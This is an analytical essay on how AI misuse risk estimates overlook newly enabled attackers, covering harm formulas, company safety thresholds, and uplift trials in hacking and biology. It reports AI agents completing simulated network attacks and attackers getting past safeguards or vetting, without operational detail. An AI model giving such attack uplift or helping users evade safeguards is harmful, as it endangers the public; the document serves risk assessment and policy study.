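# The fixed attacker population assumption in AI misuse risk estimates

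## What it means to hold the number of attackers fixed

An AI misuse risk estimate forecasts the harm that people could do with the help of AI systems, including how many cyberattacks, frauds or biological attacks to expect in a year and how much damage they would cause. AI companies, governments and independent researchers make these estimates to decide what safeguards a system needs. Every estimate depends on an assumption about who the attackers are. The fixed attacker population assumption, which is often unstated, is that AI changes neither who they are nor how many there are. Under this assumption, AI makes existing attackers faster or more successful but brings in no new ones.

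Existing attackers would attack in a given way even without the new tool, while newly enabled attackers do so only because the tool lowered the skill, cost or time needed. Holding the number of attackers fixed leaves out little of the risk for some harms. For others it leaves out most of the risk, because a tool that lowers the skill an attack requires also lets more people attempt it.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

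*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research non-profit GovAI, defines a threat model as a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm, and of how large or likely that harm might be. In AI risk work, this account includes who could cause the harm and by what route.

Security engineers use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean a description of the adversaries, attack paths and defences that matter for one particular target, such as a bank's payment system. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote an early paper on the method with three employees of the US National Security Agency. He summarised the method in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998): the analyst describes possible adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and matches those traits to the system's weaknesses. Countermeasures are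 necessary only against attacks that fit the adversaries' means and aims.

A bank testing its defences can reasonably choose the adversary in advance. It wants to know whether they would stop a criminal gang, and a single gang is enough to make the question worth asking. An estimate of yearly harm to a whole society also depends on the number of gangs, since ten do roughly ten times the harm of one. An analyst who starts by naming an adversary, as an engineer would, can easily forget to ask how many there will be.

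### The sum behind a yearly estimate

The number of attackers enters a yearly estimate through a simple sum:

*expected yearly harm = the sum over groups of people of (group size × share capable × willingness rate × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success)*

A group is a set of people with similar skills and resources, such as hobbyist hackers or biology PhDs. Group size times the share capable gives the capable population, the number of people who could carry out the attack if they tried. The willingness rate is the share of the capable population that tries in a given year. The capable population times the willingness rate gives the number of attackers, and the last three terms are used to calculate the damage from those attackers. The calculation must be done separately for each group because hobbyists and professionals differ on nearly every term.

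Researchers already use versions of this sum, for example in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The second paper presents a general method from the organisation SaferAI, which its developers have applied to cyberattacks.

The baseline is the sum calculated without AI. Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's ability compared with the other tools already available, such as a search engine. In principle, AI can change any term in the sum. Tests of AI systems come closest to measuring the chance of success, so that term tends to get the attention. An assessor holds the attacker population fixed by raising the chance of success, the attempts or the harm while keeping the first three terms at their pre-AI values. Leaving whole groups out of the sum also holds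 the population fixed.

This matters more because the groups differ so much in size. Halstead and Righetti estimate, from a small survey, that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers, and 100 to 1,000 groups on the level of well-known criminal hacking gangs. These figures are rough, but they suggest that making an attack feasible for the next tier down can multiply the number of capable actors by ten or more.

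### Four ways the population stays fixed

Few assessors write down that nobody new will attack. The assumption comes in with some other choice, usually a practical one.

An assessment may name a single type of attacker. Murray and colleagues build scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their cyber example. That is too many to model, so they drop the unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and each estimate then applies to the actor in its own scenario. Dropping those scenarios is reasonable for today's amateurs, but it is less safe when the question is what amateurs could do with a much better tool, because AI may make feasible some attacks that look unrealistic now. The SaferAI team partly allows for this by adding some novel elements to its scenarios.

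Counting the baseline from past incidents has a similar effect. Incident records include only people who had both the will and the ability to attack, so someone who wanted to release a computer worm in 2024 but couldn't is missing from them. Halstead and Righetti think there are many such people, because low-skilled individuals launched numerous worms before 2005, when security was weaker, and now seem to lack the ability. The count is still fair evidence of the risk without AI, but an assessor who only multiplies it by AI's effect on success leaves out people who would attack if AI gave them the ability.

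Murray and colleagues, who rely heavily on historical rates, acknowledge that their choice of scenarios leans towards historically common ones. They argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This is plausible for a one-year forecast but less so for longer ones. Even a year may be too long. The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that cyber risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years", in a statement quoted in Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026).

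An uplift study compares how people do on a task with and without AI help, and its result applies to people like the participants. Righetti, for example, proposes a trial that would raise concern if AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task within three months by ten percentage points. The trial would not measure what AI does for people without a degree, whose gain could be larger or smaller. Righetti makes a separate estimate for that group, but a risk estimate that used only the trial result would leave them out.

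Finally, an assessor may update the size of the capable population but keep the old willingness rate. People who consider an attack weigh the effort, the cost and the odds of success, so an easier task should tempt more of those who are able to do it. Murray and colleagues ask experts how the number of actors would change with better AI, and tell them to consider less sophisticated newcomers, so the number can rise. But they concede a similar gap, because their calculation doesn't link the chance of success to the number of people who try, although they would expect a link. Righetti's bioterrorism model raises the willingness rate of less trained groups once AI helps them.

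### An invented example

How much damage the assumption does to an estimate depends on the numbers. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 existing attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of harm. The yearly total is $50 million. AI then doubles the chance of success to 20%, and the total rises to $100 million. An assessor who holds the population fixed stops at this point and reports that AI adds $50 million a year.

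Now let AI also make the attack possible for people who could not manage it before. The table gives two versions.

| | Newly capable people | Share who try | Attempts each | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20,000 | 5% | 2 | 5% | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Case B | 1,000,000 | 2% | 5 | 8% | $20,000 | $160 million |

In Case A, 1,000 newcomers double the number of attackers but raise the total only from $100 million to $102 million. Leaving them out causes an error much smaller than the uncertainty in any real estimate. In Case B, 20,000 newcomers raise the total to $260 million. AI has added $210 million a year, and the assessor who held the population fixed found less than a quarter of that increase.

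The difference comes from how much harm each newcomer does and how many newcomers there are. An existing attacker with AI causes an expected $100,000 of harm a year, compared with $2,000 for a newcomer in Case A and $8,000 in Case B. At $2,000 each, it takes 25,000 newcomers to match the $50 million of harm that AI adds through existing attackers. If 5% of newly capable people try, that requires half a million newly capable people. Newcomers are decisive in Case B mainly because the capable population is fifty times larger, even though the willingness rate is lower than in Case A.

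An assessor can also overestimate harm by treating everyone newly capable as if they were as willing and as competent as existing attackers. In Case A, this means assuming that 20,000 people each make 10 attempts, with a 20% chance of success and $50,000 of harm per success. The estimate is then $2 billion, a thousand times too high. If the assessor gets the willingness rate right but assumes that the newcomers match existing attackers in skill and persistence, the estimate is $100 million, still fifty times too high. In Case B, assuming that the newly capable match existing attackers in both willingness and competence raises the estimate from $160 million to $100 billion.

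There are good reasons to expect newcomers not to carry out attacks. Being able to attack doesn't give someone a motive, and many people with a motive give up. Righetti estimates that of would-be bioterrorists prepared to put in a month of effort, about a third would keep going for three months and about 8% for a year. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few case studies, expert judgement and comparisons with other kinds of terrorism. They also imply that if AI shortened a year's work to a month, some of the people who now give up would finish.

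### "Only the first attacker needs skill"

The idea that a tool can enlarge the attacker population long predates present-day AI. In a 1998 discussion of fraud in electronic commerce, Schneier observed that counterfeiting paper money takes skill, equipment and organisation, and that even a hundred people who can do it will not affect the money supply. But if someone works out how to defraud an electronic payment system and posts a program on the internet, a thousand people could have it within an hour and a hundred thousand within a week. "And only the first attacker needs skill; everyone else can just use software," Schneier wrote. He repeated the line almost unchanged in his book *Secrets and Lies*.

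Schneier (2001) applied the idea to the life cycle of a software flaw. The danger is slight while nobody knows of the flaw, and it grows as someone finds it and the news spreads. Then someone writes an automatic tool for exploiting the flaw, and the danger rises "by orders of magnitude", because the tool costs nothing to copy and its users, known as script kiddies, need not understand it. The danger falls when the software's maker releases a patch, but never to zero, since many computers go without the patch. In terms of the sum, the tool raises the share capable almost at once, and the patch later lowers the chance of success.

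*Class Breaks* (2017), an essay on the blog *Schneier on Security*, applies the same reasoning to hotel doors. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the attacker must repeat the work for each lock. An attacker who finds a design flaw in an electronic lock can make a key card that opens every door of that type. If the attacker publishes the software, anyone can do the same. Attack services turned this division of labour into a business. For example, criminals rent or sell exploit kits to customers who could not build them.

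Schneier's early statements describe who can attack, without counting how many people do. If a hundred thousand people have a copy of a program, they are all able to use it, but most may never run it. Taken literally, the 1998 warning that such a program "could easily bring down a currency" comes close to implying that they are all attackers.

In a 2026 essay on skill and ability, Schneier argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring the skill also instils a moral and ethical code. People who get the ability from an AI system skip that process, and they are often outsiders not bound by professional norms. One reader of the essay added that long training also weeds out people with poor self-control. If these arguments are right, newly capable people could be more willing to attack, on average, than the trained professionals who were always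 able to. Righetti's model instead assigns people with less training a lower willingness rate than PhD biologists. Neither position is supported by much data. Righetti rates the public evidence on willingness as low and notes that experts disagree.

Another reader objected that the number of script kiddies makes no difference, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. The objection is strong for a single system, because people who run the same tool succeed and fail together. Once the owner installs the patch, the chance of success drops for all of them. The objection is weaker across a whole society, because many owners never install the patch. Anyone with the tool can then break into their computers, which only a skilled few could have done before.

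## Company safety frameworks: which attackers the thresholds name

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which the company requires added safeguards. A misuse threshold usually describes an attacker and the help an AI system would have to give that attacker before the safeguards apply. A company can write such a threshold without estimating how many of these attackers exist, so the frameworks are an obvious place to look for the fixed population assumption.

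### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. In September it still applied the April 2025 version to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The Google DeepMind entries in the table come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes that version and compares it with the other two companies' policies. The biological thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic also cover chemical weapons.

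| Threshold | Attacker named | Help that counts | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological, High | A "novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | None given |
| OpenAI, biological, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | None given |
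| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None given |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or planning and executing new kinds of attack from a general goal | None given |
| Anthropic, biological, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None given |
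| Anthropic, biological, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | None given for teams; "hundreds" of specialists |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, biological | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | None given |
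| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None given |

The only head count in the table comes from a footnote in Anthropic's policy, and it covers the specialists who could design a new weapon. If a team needs one of a few hundred people, and nearly all of them would refuse, few teams can succeed however much money they have. An AI system that replaces the specialist removes that limit. The threshold therefore concerns attackers who become capable because of AI, but Anthropic does not estimate how many teams have the money, the staff and the wish to go ahead.

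None of these thresholds names a state, but Anthropic added one in March 2025 for AI that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026, its upper biological threshold covered significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The company then conceded, in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, that many models already met a literal reading of this threshold, and revised it in May. The amount of help a threshold requires can therefore matter as much as who receives it, because almost any capable model gives some help to a team of experts.

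Anthropic has never settled on a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy described worrying cyber abilities but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues note that, as a result, no protocol in the policy applied two months later to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten trials, and OpenAI classed it as High and introduced the safeguards its framework requires.

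The two Google DeepMind thresholds are unusual because they depend on expected harm, which rises with the number of attackers. Anyone applying them literally needs an estimate of that number. OpenAI can apply its cyber thresholds just by testing what a model does.

### More attackers or more attacks

In their 2025 framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities, Google DeepMind's researchers separated two effects of AI. "Capability uplift" enables more actors to carry out an attack, which raises the share of capable people in the yearly sum. "Throughput uplift" lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same effort, which raises the number of attempts per attacker. An assessor who holds the population fixed can still count all of the throughput uplift but misses the part of the capability uplift that comes from newcomers.

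The researchers judge which kinds of AI help matter by the money, time and expertise an attack requires. They break an attack into stages and look for the ones that require enough of these resources to hold attackers back, because a large saving there changes what attackers can do, while help with a stage that already required few resources changes little.

This is a sensible way to choose what to test, and it puts both kinds of uplift on one scale. But an assessor can't work out the number of new attackers from the fall in cost alone. Halving the cost of an attack brings in many people if cost was what held them back, but very few if they had no motive or feared arrest. The assessor also needs to know how many people would attack at each level of cost, which a test of the AI system can't show.

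### What the industry asks of threat models

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the main guidance on cyber threat models from the companies themselves. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and draws on discussions among experts at the member firms. The Forum asks each company to set out the steps an attacker must take and to state its assumptions openly. Those assumptions should cover the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, which intentions are in scope, and how attackers' abilities differ, from novices to advanced persistent threats (highly skilled groups, often backed by states).

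Companies should then write detailed scenarios that each specify an attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. They should also work out which stages are hardest for attackers, in order to stop the model from helping with those. Both the scenarios and this analysis should be updated as new incidents come in.

The Forum's list of core components covers what a security engineer would expect in a good threat model, but it does not include how many attackers there are at each level of ability or how many of them would attempt an attack. The Forum also says that threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, and suggests studying catastrophic precedents such as the NotPetya malware and the Morris worm. A company that starts there is more likely to consider one very damaging attack than a hundred thousand small ones.

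The industry nevertheless focuses on newcomers. The Frontier Model Forum finds that cyber thresholds have converged on two concerns: AI that enables people with little expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. It notes that the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. These are the strongest existing attackers, whereas the fixed population assumption would lead one to expect the frameworks to leave out newcomers.

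### An estimate with N in it

Anterola and colleagues try to put the companies' thresholds on a common scale by translating them into expected harm. For each type of attack they calculate

*expected yearly harm = N × chance of success × harm per success*

where N is the number of attempts per year. N therefore combines four terms of the fuller sum: group size, share capable, willingness rate and attempts per attacker. It can rise because new people attack or because the same people attack more often, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

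For cyberattacks, they give N a value. They start from an estimate that cybercrime would cause $500 billion a year in damage worldwide without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker. They assume that AI adds attempts in proportion to the existing volume and raises the chance of success in the lower three tiers, but doesn't change the harm per success. They estimate that a publicly available model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. About 73% of that, or $49.65 billion, comes from the two least skilled tiers, through phishing, business email fraud and common malware.

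Anterola and colleagues say that share is a modelling choice, so it isn't evidence that weak attackers are important. They chose the values for each type of attack so that the total would match the $500 billion, and they describe all their parameters as illustrative.

The method also treats added attempts as a proportion of existing attempts, so a type of attack that nobody carries out today stays at zero. It gives any newcomers the success rate and the harm per success of the tier they join, which probably makes each of them look too dangerous. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and which is larger depends on the attack. The paper acknowledges that with fully autonomous AI, the volume of attacks may depend on the AI's ability instead of the number of people.

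If better defences cancelled all the added harm from the two lowest-skill attacker tiers, $18.25 billion a year would remain, still far above the $1 billion that the researchers use as a reference point for catastrophic risk. An assessor can therefore ignore those tiers when checking only whether public access exceeds that reference point, but an estimate of total added harm that left them out would miss almost three quarters of it.

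For biology, Anterola and colleagues write down the same formula but give no value to N or to the harm per attack. They develop only the chance of success, dividing it into six stages from planning to evading detection. They argue that AI affects this term most immediately and that researchers can in principle measure it. They present the result as a diagnosis of missing evidence and don't calculate expected casualties. This is more candid than filling the gap with an arbitrary number, but it means their analysis is the same whether there are ten would-be attackers or a thousand. Righetti's bioterrorism model attempts to get from a threshold to expected deaths.

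### Do thresholds fix the population?

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This wording doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each user or to all of them together. If, hypothetically, AI raised each person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by one in ten million, the increase would seem negligible for any one person. Across a million people, it would add one expected catastrophe every ten years.

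The charge of assuming a fixed attacker population is harder to sustain against OpenAI's framework, which clearly allows for newly enabled attackers. One of its tests for tracking a risk is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce it at that scale, at that cost or "by that threat actor". An attack that only experts could carry out before therefore counts as new if novices can now do it. The framework also describes the risk behind its High biological threshold as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups. It does not estimate how many new attackers to expect.

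Defenders of thresholds can also reply that a threshold is a trigger rather than a risk estimate, and can work without a forecast, just as a sprinkler turns on at a set temperature however many fires are expected. Early versions of Anthropic's policy worked this way. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that they tied levels of capability to required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar cyber trigger, which applies as soon as a model can complete the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They say the trigger would stand even if their dollar figures changed.

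This reply is right about when safeguards begin, but it doesn't settle how strong they should be. OpenAI requires its internal Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which seems hard to do without some idea of how many people will try to get past them. On the cyber figures of Anterola and colleagues, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. If twice as many people attacked, doubling the added harm, the limit would be about 0.74%. Safeguards that only just met the first limit would then be too weak, even though the trigger for requiring them would be the same.

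Another defence is that thresholds naming novices already cover the largest group of potential attackers. Halstead and Righetti's rough figures support this for cyberattacks, since hobbyist hackers far outnumber professionals. The biological thresholds name people with some technical training, so they do not directly cover the larger number of people with none.

A threshold based on help to novices may be reached only after a model already helps people who are slightly more skilled. For example, a model might give decisive help to people with a master's degree in biology but not enough to those with only a basic background. It would have enabled new attackers, yet it may meet neither the novice threshold nor the expert one. The companies have reduced this gap by acting early. Anthropic declared its lower threshold provisionally crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5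 as High for biology in 2025 while saying it lacked definitive evidence. Acting early in this way protects against undercounting attackers more than a more exact definition of "novice" would.

An attacker's skill matters much less when the attack is fully autonomous. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Roughly anyone who can get access to such a model and evade its safeguards could carry out the attacks it can run by itself, so the number of capable attackers depends on the terms of release. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by multiplying harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for vetted users and can be higher when anyone can download the model. They chose the factors without measurements of how often people get past vetting or monitoring.

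### Harms from many weak attackers

A company could count novices perfectly and still leave out most of the harm they do, because the frameworks cover only severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola and colleagues attribute $49.65 billion a year in harm to low-skilled attackers, which would fall below that threshold even if every phishing email and fraud were counted together. In the invented Case B, newcomers did most of the added harm, but that harm would also be far below the threshold.

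OpenAI's definition doesn't require the damage to come from a single attack, so small harms could in principle add up to a severe one. Such harms are less likely to count, though, because a tracked risk must also cause harm that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy. A slow rise in fraud is hard to fit into either description, since banks can refund victims and police can pursue offenders. OpenAI handles AI persuasion outside the framework, partly because, in its view, many of the challenges persuasion poses need society-wide solutions.

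This exclusion has exceptions. OpenAI explains its High cyber threshold partly by the danger of "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which could include many small ones. Meta goes further, with a threshold that the Frontier Model Forum lists as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. Meta's example shows that companies can write thresholds for cumulative harm.

The Forum distinguishes uplift that helps a single actor carry out a large attack from cumulative uplift, in which a population of novices together shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. It says that how to define the two remains an open question. Testing one novice at a time would not reveal cumulative uplift. A company could find that each novice gains only a little, and correctly conclude that none of them can cause a catastrophe, while the combined burden on victims and police grows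 a great deal.

Companies have a reasonable argument for leaving these harms out. Safety frameworks govern a company's most drastic decisions, including whether to stop developing a model, and ordinary fraud seldom justifies such decisions. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many lesser harms, and Anthropic has a separate usage policy. But it is a mistake to read "below the threshold" as an estimate that AI adds little to crime.

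### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, has a similar limit because its test for catastrophic risk does not involve the number of attackers. Anterola and colleagues summarise the test as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and stress that the harm must arise from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the test. By their account, the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a shared standard, so the state could not easily enforce a requirement to count attackers. A company that promised to estimate attacker numbers would have to do so, but the test gives companies no particular reason to make that promise.

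The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a full estimate. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm from each systemic risk. The code also treats lower barriers to entry for malicious actors as one way a model can create biological or cyber risk. Neither provision mentions the number of attackers, but a company can't estimate the probability of an attack without at least a rough idea of how many people will attempt it. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a signatory what number it assumed.

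## Uplift studies: who takes part and whom they stand for

An uplift study comes closer than any other evidence to measuring how AI changes what people can do, but it gives success rates for only a few dozen or a few hundred volunteers. To estimate risk, an assessor needs to know how many people anywhere could now carry out an attack, and so has to decide which people the volunteers represent.

### A trial of hacking with AI help

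The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to find out how much AI helps non-expert hackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on 157 people who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

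Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and the gains in completing a whole attack generally weren't either. The speed figures cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished, so they don't show how much faster any given person became.

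AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This may matter more than speed when counting newly enabled attackers, since many people who could learn to hack presumably give up near the start.

A hacking contest run by the company Hack The Box suggests instead that AI helps skilled teams more than novices. Elite teams that used AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). However, only 120 of the 1,078 entrants used agents, and those teams may have differed from the rest to begin with. The contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though RAND's evidence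 that novices gain more is not strong either.

The trial soon went out of date. In April 2026, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands by itself, with instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most of the human participants had failed with eight hours and a chatbot.

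### Trials of novices in biology

The best-known early biology studies tested written work. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without AI and found no significant difference in quality. Both studies used models that are long outdated, and a written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

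The largest trial since then took place in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on tasks that model parts of a virology workflow, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%) (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

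People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Transcripts from the trial suggest that novices' lack of hands-on laboratory skill only partly explains the weak result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, find that the models often gave wrong advice, even on steps that need no manual skill, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore show a larger effect.

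AI has helped novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the most involved problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which the blog post *Novice Uplift?* cites in criticizing the 4.16 figure.

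Most other trials have been very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was too small to give a statistically significant result. Small trials also inform release decisions. The AI company Reflection recruited 20 people without a science or engineering background and asked them to write a plan for a biological weapons task. Ten used its model Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection used the result as one piece of evidence about the risk of releasing Beam, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a single submission could shift a group's average substantially.

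Reflection's trial compared its model with Kimi K3 and had no group without AI, so it can't show how many people AI as a whole has made capable. If a new model helps novices no more than Kimi K3 does, releasing it may add little risk. But a series of companies could each find no gain over the previous rival's model while the number of capable people grew each time.

### From a success rate to a number of people

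An assessor can turn a trial result into a head count with a short sum:

*newly capable people = the sum over groups of (group size × change in success rate)*

The change is the difference in percentage points between people with AI and people without it. In the RAND trial, the change on the easiest attack was 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. If, for illustration, the novices stood for the roughly one million hobbyist hackers in Halstead and Righetti's estimate, and the technical participants for 100,000 individual professionals, AI would have made 180,000 hobbyists and 5,000 professionals newly capable of that attack.

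Neither number is very reliable. The changes in success rate may be due to chance, the group sizes are rough, and RAND's novices may be less skilled than people who hack as a hobby. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on group size. In the trial alone, technical participants gained about a quarter as much as novices, but in the head count they make up less than 3% of the newly capable.

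The April 2026 retest changes the calculation again. If anyone who can install Claude Code can solve the challenges, the success rate among hobbyists rises by nearly the whole share who could not solve them before. The estimate for the easiest attack would then rise from 180,000 towards a million in less than a year, even if the number of hobbyists stayed the same. An assessor still using the 2025 trial would miss most of the people in the new estimate.

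This calculation needs improvements expressed in percentage points rather than ratios. A fourfold improvement from 5% adds 1,500 people in every 10,000, while a fourfold improvement from 0.01% adds three. The figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is also hard to use because it describes the accuracy of people's answers rather than the share of people who could complete a task. A rise in average accuracy might mean that everyone improved a little or that a few people improved a lot. Speed is even harder to convert, because doing a task twice as fast makes someone newly capable only if they previously lacked the time.

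### Volunteers and attackers

Uplift trials can't be run on actual attackers. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that the most informative experiment would need the cooperation of bad actors, and that giving a propaganda agency a new AI system to see what it does would clearly be unethical. They also think it is easy to misjudge who the attackers will be. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

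Volunteers therefore stand in for attackers, and in some ways they make attackers look more capable than they are. Active Site advertised at local universities, among other places, and 81% of its participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science. They worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory that supplied the materials, so they didn't have to hide purchases or fear arrest. An assessor who applied their success rate to all adults would almost certainly overestimate how many could succeed.

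Pay and a timetable also helped keep participants in the study. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Few people who casually consider an attack would do that much work unpaid, and estimates of how long attackers persist suggest that most give up. But a committed attacker can continue beyond eight weeks, and can also study the subject at home and ask others for help, which Active Site's participants could not do.

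The two large trials differed in whether AI companies' safeguards were in place. Half of RAND's participants with AI access had a model refuse some of their requests, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Active Site used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. RAND's result is closer to what a casual misuser of a public chatbot would experience, and it will probably understate the help available to determined attackers, who may get past the safeguards or download a model that has none. Active Site's result fits those attackers better but will overstate the help if applied to everyone with a chatbot account.

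The largest gap between trial participants and real attackers may be prior skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with a university-level grounding in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 result tended in the same direction. Yet Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Its researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this for only one task, and nearly all the participants were beginners. Trials of novices therefore leave out the better-prepared people whom thresholds based on novices can also miss.

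Attackers also select themselves, since people who find they are good at the tasks involved are more likely to attempt an attack. A trial measures the average success rate of everyone who signed up, including those with no aptitude. That average can be accurate for the whole group but too low for the people who would attempt an attack.

A researcher on the Active Site trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. That is a fair reading of the evidence, so an assessor can't correct a trial result by always adjusting it in the cautious direction.

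### When nobody succeeds

Trials of dangerous tasks often end with few successes or none. The true success rate may be above zero even when nobody succeeds, so entering a zero in the sum can understate the risk. Suppose 50 volunteers with AI help attempt a task and all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 6%, so 6% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound after *n* attempts with no success at roughly 3 divided by *n*.

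If the volunteers stand for a group of 20 million people, a rate of 6% means 1.2 million capable people. The table gives the bound for larger trials of the same group.

| Volunteers, none of whom succeed | Upper bound on the success rate | Upper bound on capable people in a group of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1.2 million |
| 150 | 2% | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60,000 |
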